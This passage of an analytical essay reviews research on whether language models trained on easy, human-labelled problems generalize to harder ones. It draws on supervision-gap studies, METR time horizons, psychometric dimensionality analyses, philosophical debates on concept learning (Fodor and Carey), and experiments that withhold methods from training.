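The optimistic result of Hase and colleagues compares three versions of a model on the same hard questions. One has had easy examples, one has had hard examples, and one has had none. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is

(Easy − None) / (Hard − None),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 8/10, or 80%, of the gap.

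The hard questions were mostly a few years of schooling, or a few steps, beyond the easy ones. In science questions from American schools, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. Arithmetic word problems counted as easy if they took two or three steps to solve and hard if they took six to eleven. Another test used high-school science as easy and college science as hard. The researchers either put eight to ten solved examples in the prompt or lightly trained the model on 160 questions.

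Easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for all six human measures, and they did as well as hard examples on the two sets of science questions. On college science, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states did better with easy labels that had a 10% error rate than with hard labels that had a 20% error rate.

Performance suffered more when the training examples were much easier than the test questions. When Hase and colleagues tested on college science and replaced eighth-grade examples with third-grade ones, the share of the gap recovered fell from 74% to 57%. That is still a large share, and it is hard to believe that ten third-grade examples taught the model any college physics. If, as Hase and colleagues suspect, the examples mainly drew out knowledge from the model's earlier training, the experiment provides little evidence about problems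 whose concepts that training didn't cover.

### When transfer stayed close to the training level

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came to a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected results from a public leaderboard for six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. The datasets contain between 756 and 12,032 questions each and cover school science, arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, university-level exam questions, a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and long stories, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of inference.

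For each dataset, the researchers fitted a Rasch model, sorted the questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. To check the ranking, they tested newer models that had not been used to produce it, and accuracy fell from the easiest bin to the hardest. They then trained each of seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared each result with the model's accuracy before training.

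The gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap widened. On the university-level questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but poorly from the middle of the range upwards. When the gap was wide enough, accuracy often fell below its level before training. Some datasets did not follow this pattern. Training on any bin of the school science questions made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On the word problems, one family of models transferred moderately well and another hardly at all.

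Kordi and colleagues also compared their scores with the human measures, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps in the same dataset had a correlation of only −0.08, although both seem to measure length. In the arithmetic word problems, the correlation with the number of steps was 0.49, perhaps because nearly every step there is a simple calculation and a longer solution just has more of them. In the university-level questions, those with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28).

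### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues think that earlier work overestimated transfer because it relied on human measures of difficulty. If human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, a "hard" set chosen by school grade contains many questions that are easy for models. They also point out that ten difficulty bins allow much wider gaps than two or three, and that they used more kinds of question.

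The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with model loss. The results also differ because Hase and colleagues compare the gain from easy data with the gain from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare the trained model with the same model before training. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions before training and 62% afterwards, whether it trained on easy or on hard data. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered 100% of the gap, and Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of two points. Both would be right, and their figures for school science may reflect such a case, in which no training data helped much.

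Kordi and colleagues also trained their models differently. They changed all the weights of models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and went through each bin five times, which can damage abilities a model already has. On the reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bin got worse at easy questions. They can't have lacked the concepts for these questions, because they had answered more of them correctly before. Some of the decline from easy to hard may have the same cause, so a failure to transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the harder bin needs new ideas.

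Both studies find that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grows. This is the finding that matters most for oversight, because the problems for which we most want transfer are harder than any that anyone can label. Neither study can explain the weakening, because ranking questions by difficulty doesn't show whether a harder question is longer than those in training or different in kind.

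### Looking for more than one dimension

The Rasch model assigns each test-taker a single ability. If long sums and necklace problems drew on two separate abilities, the model would still estimate one difficulty per question and would not reveal the second ability. Paquin and Jain make this objection to earlier uses of item response theory on language models. Testing whether difficulty has several dimensions requires a model that allows for more than one.

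Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did this for planning problems, such as working out which actions are possible and which goals are reachable. They gave 1,040 questions of eight kinds to eleven open models, with and without room to reason, and compared fits with one to four abilities. The version they preferred has two, and a correct answer needs both:

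P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

One version of the model multiplies two factors, one for each ability, to get the chance of success. If the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.2, the chance is 0.18, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 0.20. This version predicted 86.1% of held-out responses correctly, against 84.7% for a model with a single ability. A version in which strength in one ability could offset weakness in the other was no more accurate than the single-ability model.

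The first ability, which concerns the immediate effects of actions, improved with larger models and longer written reasoning. The second, which concerns what one can reach at all and what every successful plan must pass through, barely improved. More reasoning therefore helped with one kind of difficulty but did little for the other. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, though, and the strongest current systems may be better at both. Weakness in the second ability also doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since finding everything reachable can require a long search.

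Other analyses come closer to a single dimension. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examined 29 models on 428 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The eight subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of response, below the 4.2% the researchers had set as the threshold for evidence of separate abilities. In simulations where every model had just one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance. The tests could have detected clearly distinct abilities but not small differences. They also looked only for differences between subjects, so they could have missed differences within a subject, such as between a long calculation and an obscure lemma that may both be labelled "mathematics".

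Paquin and Jain analysed 1,000 models on all 14,042 questions of MMLU. They found two abilities, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, with a correlation of 0.965, which is reliably but only slightly below 1. The content of the questions also explained little of their difficulty. Word count accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and a language model that read the whole question and the answer options accounted for about 13%, roughly as much as the subject alone.

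The count also depends on the test. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculates an "effective dimensionality" for 22 benchmarks. It equals 1 if a single pattern of success and failure accounts for all the differences between models, and K if K independent patterns contribute equally. It was 1.5 for a benchmark for calling software functions that lists 20 categories, 6.8 for the university-level questions that Kordi and colleagues used, and 7.9 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects. These are upper limits, and correcting for a known bias roughly halves them, but the last two still have more than one dimension. Sha and Zhao stress that the number depends on the models tested as well as the benchmark, so it can change as new models appear.

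Studies of whole benchmarks also disagree. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor, while *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selects four. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor so often dominates because language models are all first trained to predict internet text, and this shared training may outweigh all other influences.

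If that is right, finding a single dimension would only weakly support premise 2. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both rise with age, so a single number would describe their results quite well on a mixed set of tests, some about reaching high shelves and some about defining words. But a child who stands on a box can reach higher without knowing more words. Similarly, models with more training tend to be better at long calculations and to know more lemmas, so the two abilities rise together across the models on a leaderboard. They may not rise together when a developer trains one model only on short calculations. Finding several dimensions is evidence that difficulty is not one quantity, but finding one dimension doesn't show that harder problems are made of the same parts as easy ones.

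### Task duration as a measure of difficulty

The best case for treating difficulty as length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. An agent's 50% time horizon h is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated it by fitting

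P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls. This has the same form as the Rasch model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from a stopwatch instead of the models' own results.

The measure works well. Average success fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an R² of about 0.8. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, some 70,000 times GPT-2's horizon. Since human time predicts success over such a wide range, it is reasonable to suspect that hard tasks are largely long ones.

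But the trend compares successive models, each trained more than the last, often on harder tasks. It doesn't show that a model trained only on ten-minute tasks can do ten-hour ones, which is what easy-to-hard training would need.

METR's notion of a long task also differs from length in the theorems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people. It excludes a search for particular items in ten million words for the same reason. But the length theorems handle this kind of growth well, as when a model must find a given symbol in an ever longer text. METR's typical long task is the repair of a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and the new problems need not resemble the old ones.

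How long a task takes a person depends heavily on what they already know. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Much of the extra time presumably went on learning how the code worked. The performance of AI agents matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A three-hour task may therefore consist of three hours of familiar steps, or of a long search for the right idea followed by ten minutes' work.

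Tasks of equal duration differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If duration were all that mattered, we would expect mixed results on nearly all of them.

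The way success declines with task length supports the same conclusion. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, as it would if every minute carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success would then fall to 80% at log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 of the half-life, so the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Success therefore falls more gradually than a constant risk would imply, as happens when some tasks are much riskier per minute than others.

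Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of the data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Difficulty rose with human time overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why tasks longer than those in the data should follow the same relation. They also cite studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

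To look for differences other than length, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Novelty is the factor closest to an unfamiliar concept, but an overall score for 16 factors can't show how much novelty contributed.

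By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also notes that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

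METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, whose results a computer cannot simply check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff had models design evaluations and considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person can score an argument in far less than a week, so duration alone can't explain the models' trouble with it.

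## What it means for a concept to be absent from training

A long task, or one with a high difficulty score, may require a concept that the solver has never met, but neither its length nor its score shows whether it does. To find out, we first have to decide what it means for a concept to be absent from training. The concept might be impossible to define from anything in training. It might be definable, but only by an expression too long to use. Or it might have a short definition whose terms never appeared together in a training problem.

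### Undefinable, too long or unused

Suppose a model learns to judge rules for when a burglar alarm should ring, depending on which switches are on. In the training problems, the rules combine switches using only "and" and "or", as in "A and B, or C".

Another possible rule is that the alarm rings when exactly one of A and B is on. The concept "exactly one" is undefinable relative to "and" and "or", meaning that no combination of them expresses it, however long. Under any rule made from those two words, turning on another switch never silences a ringing alarm. But the "exactly one" rule requires the alarm to ring when only A is on and stop when B is turned on too.

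If training also supplied "not", the concept can be defined in nine words as "A and not B, or B and not A". The training problems may have used "and", "or" and "not" thousands of times without ever combining them in this way, leaving the concept unused despite its short definition.

Some concepts can be defined, but only at impractical length. One example is the rule that an alarm rings when an odd number of forty switches are on. Suppose every rule has to be a list of cases joined by "or", where each case specifies that certain switches are on and others off. Each case must mention all forty switches. If it left one out, flipping that switch would change the number of switches that are on from odd to even, and the case would still apply. So each case covers a single setting of the forty switches, and the list needs 2³⁹ cases, or about 550 billion.

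That figure depends on the language. If we write A ⊕ B for "exactly one of A and B", the rule becomes S₁ ⊕ S₂ ⊕ … ⊕ S₄₀, which has 79 symbols. Even without the new symbol, a language that allows rules inside rules can express it with only 1,792 mentions of switches, by combining switches in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A concept can therefore be far too long in one language and manageable in another that has the same basic words.

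### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than those they already hold. Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, reconstructs the classic version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept C is to form a hypothesis of the form "a thing is C exactly when it is F" and then confirm it.
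2. To form that hypothesis, the learner must already be able to express F.
3. If C is complex, the learner can express F using simpler concepts. For example, someone can learn what a bachelor is from "unmarried", "adult" and "male".
4. If C is primitive, nothing simpler expresses F, so the learner needs C itself to form the hypothesis.
5. Therefore nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Philosophers and linguists have failed to define everyday concepts in simpler terms, so most of them are probably primitive.
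7. Therefore people do not learn most of their everyday concepts.

The claim about expressive power needs only the first five steps. Learning a complex concept adds no power, because the learner could already express it, and nobody can learn a primitive concept, which would add power. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares this to the programming language Python, in which no program can expand what the language can express.

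The argument applies to neural networks too. Training changes a network's weights, but the architecture determines in advance which functions the weights can produce. As Rule and Piantadosi put it, changing the weights doesn't change the space of things the network can learn.

Critics have disputed several of the steps. The psychologist Susan Carey rejects step 1, pointing out in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) that an animal can learn to avoid a food after being sick once, without choosing between hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi argue that a concept may have parts even if it contains no simpler concepts. A computer file is made of bits, not smaller files, and a mind could likewise build concepts from parts that are not concepts.

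Fodor later dropped step 6 and made the conclusion stronger. By 2008 he held that nobody can learn even a complex concept such as "green or triangular", because anyone who tests a hypothesis about green or triangular things is already thinking with that concept. By this standard, a model that can represent the rule "A and not B, or B and not A" already has the concept "exactly one", even if it has never represented that rule. The argument then covers every kind of concept, but it no longer distinguishes the concepts a learner uses from those it merely could use.

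### Carey's reply

Carey holds that people do acquire new primitives, and her main example is how children learn to count. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes two ways infants represent number. One is approximate, so seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The other tracks individual objects but fails above three. Infants who see three objects go into a box reach in for exactly three, but those who see four go in and take out one do not keep searching for the rest. Neither system can represent exactly fifteen.

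Two-year-olds in many countries learn to recite "one, two, three, four" long before they know what the words mean. A child at this stage hands over one penny when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for two or five. Over the following months the child learns "two" and then "three". About a year and a half after learning the list, the child works out how counting represents number.

Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), she describes the memorised list as a placeholder. At first its words have an order but no more numerical meaning than "a, b, c, d". The child attaches the first few words to small sets of objects, notices that the next word goes with a set that has one more object, and concludes that this holds for the whole list. The child gets the meaning of "seven" by combining the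 ordered list with the representation of small sets, without defining it in terms of anything an infant can represent.

Science lessons can work in a similar way. Many children have a single notion of heaviness that covers both weight and density, and they say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. To these children, "density equals weight divided by volume" is a placeholder, since they have no separate notions for "weight" and "density". One curriculum has students consider how fifty grains of rice can have a measurable weight if one grain weighs nothing. It then uses boxes of dots to represent volume as the number of boxes, weight as the number of dots, and density as the number of dots per box.

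Georges Rey objects that this process assumes what it is meant to explain. In *Innate and Learned* (Rey, 2014), he argues that a child who generalises from a few number words must choose among infinitely many hypotheses that fit, and must already be able to express the one chosen. For example, the words "one" to "four" also fit a rule on which every later word means "many". The same problem arose with the sums below 1,000. Rey grants that bootstrapping can add to the concepts a child actually uses, but denies that it increases what the child's mind could express in principle.

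Carey accepts the distinction but considers the second notion empty. If people possess every concept they could eventually come to use, then babies possess the concept of a quark, and nobody on either side would dispute it. Likewise, some setting of the weights lets a large enough neural network test whether a six-digit number is prime, so in Rey's sense the network can express primality before any training. We can't infer from this whether training it on sums would ever lead to those weights.

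Margolis and Laurence (2011) argue in *Beyond the building blocks model* that bootstrapping is not the only way to gain a new primitive, and Cain describes one of the alternatives they propose. A child sees a dog, forms a new mental symbol for its characteristic shape, and assumes that everything the symbol covers shares a hidden nature. Cain agrees that one could learn a primitive this way but doubts that children do, because an example rarely shows which hidden nature matters. The hidden nature of milk, for instance, could be its chemistry or its being made by a mammal to feed its young, and a laboratory copy would be milk only by the first standard.

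### What Fodor and Carey each get right

Rule and Piantadosi offer a way to reconcile the two positions. Some systems are universal, meaning they can express every possible computation, as a Turing machine can. Learning a concept therefore can't increase a universal system's expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people are universal in this sense, and that Fodor's limit therefore can't be what stops anyone from learning.

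But names do help real learners, who have limited memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. If it names one group of three symbols and then another, it can combine the two names to express something that takes six symbols, which it couldn't do otherwise. Naming groups of symbols this way, known as chunking, increases what a limited mind can express, though it would add nothing for a mind without such limits.

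So Fodor is right about what a learner could express with unlimited resources, but as Carey argues, this doesn't determine what the learner will actually come to use. Undefinability also matters more for the extrapolation theorems than for the models. A language model that writes out its steps can in principle carry out any computation, as Kraus and colleagues proved for transformers with enough names, so every computable concept is definable for it. But the theorem about length covers only tasks with a program in C-RASP. PARITY is undefinable in C-RASP, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though such a model can in principle compute it.

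Carey's examples are only partly encouraging for training on easy problems. Children get their placeholders, such as the count list and the formula for density, from adults. Scientists have to invent their own, which Carey notes took Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell years. Easy problems can even hinder later learning. According to Carey, early arithmetic lessons entrench the idea that numbers are counting numbers, and half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT, a university entrance test, do not understand fractions and decimals.

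### Thirty definitions

A new name can look like a new concept or like a new combination of old ones, depending on whether we write out what it stands for. Start with the instruction "add 1" and define

f₁ = "add 1, then add 1 again",

f₂ = "do f₁, then do f₁ again",

and so on up to f₃₀. Each definition uses the previous one twice, so each doubles the length of the full expression. After ten definitions it contains 1,024 additions, after twenty about a million, and after thirty 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824. The thirty definitions fit on a page. Someone who read out the full expression at ten additions per second would need more than three years.

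In the original vocabulary, f₃₀ is only a very long combination of "add 1". Someone who knows f₂₉ can understand it as a combination of two familiar steps, but for someone who knows only "add 1" and cannot read a billion symbols, it is for practical purposes a new concept.

Ordinary mathematics relies on the same device. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* discusses a proposal that human mathematics has followed the pattern of place notation, which writes a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Compression is all you need* using Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. They compared the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every defined term by its definition until only basic symbols remained. The written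 length was about the same at every depth of nesting, while the expanded length grew exponentially with depth.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts the layers of nested definitions beneath nearly 54,000 of Mathlib's definitions and finds a median of 7 and a maximum of 60. The deepest are in measure theory, the branch of mathematics behind integration and probability. If each of the 60 layers used the previous one twice, the full expression would have more than a billion billion symbols. Everything a student learns about integration could be expressed in the basic symbols, but nobody could integrate using those symbols alone.

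### Definitions and lemmas in logic

In logic, an explicit definition introduces a new symbol and states what it abbreviates. Adding such a definition to a theory doesn't let us prove anything new in the old vocabulary, because in any proof that uses the symbol, we can replace the symbol with the expression it stands for.

Adding something a theory could not express is sharply different from abbreviating what it already can. Multiplication is an example of such an addition to a theory that has only addition. The usual rules, x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = x × y + x, describe multiplication without giving a formula for it in terms of addition, and no such formula exists. These rules make it possible to define the primes, which addition alone could not do.

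Proofs also use lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and then applied many times. In the 1930s, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in ordinary logic can be rewritten without them, but the new proof may be enormously longer. Suppose we know only that 0 is "reachable" and that if x is reachable, so is x + 1. A direct proof that 2³⁰ is reachable takes about a billion steps. A shorter proof starts with the lemma that, for every x, if x is reachable, so is x + 2. Applying this lemma twice proves the same for x + 4, applying that one twice proves it for x + 8, and so on. The thirtieth lemma, applied to 0, shows that 2³⁰ is reachable.

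More abstract lemmas shorten the proof far more. Call y "good" if adding 2^y to any reachable number gives another reachable number. 0 is good, because 2⁰ = 1. If y is good, so is y + 1, because adding 2^(y+1) is the same as adding 2^y twice. The good numbers therefore obey the same two rules as the reachable ones, and we can repeat the construction with "good" in place of "reachable". Each repetition adds only a few lines to the proof, but lets us reach 2 to the power of the number we could reach before.

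Five levels of this construction prove that 65,536 is reachable. A sixth level proves the same for 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. A proof without lemmas would have to reach that number one step at a time. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently used similar constructions to show that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed stack of exponentials.

### Absence is relative to a vocabulary and a budget

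We can call a concept absent only relative to a vocabulary and to limits on the length of its definition and the learner's effort. For example, "an odd number of the forty switches are on" can't be defined using only "and" and "or". It can be defined by listing cases, but the list is impractically long. If the learner has ⊕ (exclusive or), the definition is short.

The budget has to cover finding a definition as well as writing it down. A vocabulary of 20 symbols allows 20¹², or about 4 million billion, strings of 12 symbols. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 130 years. A learner with no other guidance needs about 52 bits of information to pick out the right string. Rule and Piantadosi stress that selecting one hypothesis from a huge space takes a great deal of information. If no easy problem requires the concept, the labels on those problems provide none of that information,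 and any guidance must come from the learner's earlier training or built-in preferences.

Any given vocabulary sharply separates the concepts it can define from those it cannot. This could be seen as a difference in kind, but where the separation falls depends on the vocabulary. *origins of concepts* (2020) argues that no fixed set of primitives seems sufficient for human thought, so people must be able to extend the set, and that they cannot do this by recombining old concepts. Undefinability supports this view, since no definition using only "and" and "or", however long, can express "exactly one". But adding "not" to the vocabulary makes it definable.

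Carey's work on heaviness poses a harder problem for the relative view. A child with a single notion of heaviness has to give it up, whereas a definition only adds to the concepts the child already has. If every training problem compares two objects of the same size, the heavier one is always denser, so a learner with a single notion gets every answer right. A larger budget would not help this learner, because the problems contain no evidence that weight and density are different quantities. Even a learner with short definitions of both would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

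This is an exception to the idea that absence is only a matter of vocabulary and budget, but it does not require a difference in kind. Training lacked the evidence to distinguish the two rules. One comparison between a large piece of cork and a small piece of lead would supply it, just as one timed delivery was enough for the eleventh courier.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Discussions of whether AI can invent anything often use cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her definitions. Combinational creativity connects familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities, such as the positions in a game, while following its rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops some of the rules that define the space.

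Combinational creativity naturally matches concepts that can be defined briefly but are unused, such as "exactly one" for a model that knows "and", "or" and "not". Exploratory creativity comes closest to concepts that can be defined only at impractical length. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. The rules of Go already determine which moves win, and in principle one could find them by checking every possible continuation. Nobody could do that in practice, so a good player needs shorter ways to recognise a strong move. Transformational creativity looks most like adding a primitive that makes an undefinable concept definable.

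The last match is the weakest, because an idea can be transformational in Boden's sense and still have a short definition in the old vocabulary. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* lists non-Euclidean geometry among its examples of transformational creativity, and inventing it did mean giving up Euclid's rule that exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to that line. But Euclid's own vocabulary can describe a geometry where this rule fails. If the whole plane is the inside of a circle and the "lines" are its chords, then many lines through a point outside a given line never meet that line.

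Exploration doesn't fit neatly either, because a search that follows the rules may well find a concept with a short definition. The mismatch arises because Boden classifies what a thinker does with a set of rules, without measuring definition length, while the three senses of absence concern how a concept relates to a vocabulary and how long its definition is.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's scheme no longer fits AI, and that Boden would now have to ask whether AI output is genuine conceptual transformation or an imitation of it produced by combination at enormous scale. The thirty definitions suggest that these are not always distinct, because a combination of a billion symbols can itself be a new concept. Whether someone calls it a transformation depends on the vocabulary they start from.

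### The vocabulary gap

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) nevertheless defend a difference in kind. They argue that current AI is good at searching for solutions within a given set of concepts, but that major advances often come from introducing new ones, such as negative numbers, entropy or the gene. Models have many concepts, but these come from their training data. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the vocabulary gap.

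They don't count every new name as a new concept of the right sort. A name has to be worth having. Let L(π) be the length of a new primitive's definition in the old language, and let L^B(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a search budget B. If it finds none, L^B(f) is infinite. The new primitive π counts as "generative" for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions:

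- *Compression.* L(π) plus the total length of the solutions in the new language is less than their total length in the old one.
- *Feasibility.* For some of the tasks, the system could find no solution within B before and can find one now.

For example, defining the symbol ⊕ takes nine words, and each use replaces nine words with three symbols, saving six. By the second use, the symbol has saved more than its definition added. Suppose also that the system must write rules as lists of cases and cannot handle any rule longer than a million words. Without ⊕, it cannot write the rule about forty switches. If it can find the 79-symbol version, ⊕ also meets the feasibility condition.

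But if the system can put rules inside rules, it may find the version with 1,792 mentions of switches, in which case ⊕ makes nothing newly feasible in this example. With an unlimited budget, no definable primitive could meet the feasibility condition, since the system would already have found a solution without it. By Cao and Yang's own definition, whether a concept expands what a system can do depends on the system's language and budget. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that closed-ended and open-ended systems differ qualitatively and that larger models and more computation do not necessarily bring the two closer.

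Cao and Yang also describe four levels of AI system. Level 0 systems produce an answer without testing and improving it. Level 1 systems improve their answers against a fixed test, as AlphaEvolve does when it searches for better algorithms. Level 2 systems can add abstractions within a domain that people have chosen. DreamCoder, for example, solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into named functions, and reuses those functions in later tasks. A level 3 system would invent concepts and revise the standards for judging them. Cao and Yang place no current general AI system at this level.

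DreamCoder already invents reusable abstractions, though only within narrow formal languages, so it matters more to the argument than its place on the ladder suggests. Doing the same over a much wider range of tasks seems at least partly a difference of degree. To show that a gap remains, Cao and Yang ask whether a model with no mathematical training would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. They write that no current system would, but they did not run the test. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake ran the nearest experiment, which is much narrower. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), they withheld zero from small language models.

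It is easy to misjudge whether a program has invented a new concept. In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, a program that seemed to discover mathematical concepts by making small changes to other programs. As Cao and Yang recount, Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the language he had used to write those programs, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. A concept that looked new to an observer differed by only a few symbols from a program the system already had.

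A large computing budget may also reduce the need for new concepts. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, proposes that inventing an abstraction is worthwhile when the expected effort of finding it, plus the effort of solving the problem with it, is less than the effort of solving the problem without it. John Napier developed logarithms because long multiplications were tedious and error-prone. A machine that multiplies quickly and never tires would have had less need for them. Aenugu therefore suggests that human-like limits might help AI find useful abstractions. This could matter for oversight, because a solution that a machine can write out in full may be far too long for a person to follow.

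Cao and Yang's strongest point is about what they call the verifier gap. A system that comes up with a useful concept still has to recognise that it is worth keeping, and much of the concept's value may lie in problems the system can't yet state. Training on easy problems with trusted labels has this limitation too. It rewards a concept that helps to solve those problems, but if the system can solve them all without the concept, the labels give it no reason to keep it.

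## Experiments that withhold a method or concept and then test for it

Researchers can deliberately leave a method or concept out of a model's training and then test the model on problems that require it. They therefore know how the harder problems differ from the easy ones, which a difficulty score doesn't show. This only works for tasks with known answers, and most of these experiments use small models because large ones are expensive to train.

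### Larger problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each built around one method and adjustable in complexity. Its tests follow Boden's typology of creativity. Exploratory tests use larger versions of the training problems, compositional tests combine two skills that the model was trained on separately, and transformative tests require a different method. For each setting, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

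In the exploratory tests, the model was trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and then tested on higher ones. The results varied greatly between subjects. On Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet, the model started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 points above them. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 above them. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. After training on levels 1 to 4, accuracy at level 5 remained at 3%.

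The result for common divisors is poor even though the higher levels need no new idea. Euclid's algorithm works for whole numbers of any size. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until nothing is left over. For 21,385 and 2,961, one of the OMEGA examples, it takes three divisions:

21,385 = 7 × 2,961 + 658

2,961 = 4 × 658 + 329

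658 = 2 × 329

The answer is 329. OMEGA ranks these problems by the logarithm of the answer, not by the number of steps. Dividing both numbers by 329 gives 65 and 9, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The algorithm again takes three divisions, with the same quotients 7, 4 and 2. The level can therefore rise while the procedure stays the same and only the numbers get longer. Extrapolation theory covers this kind of growth, so the failure lies with the trained model (premise 3) and not with the problems (premise 2).

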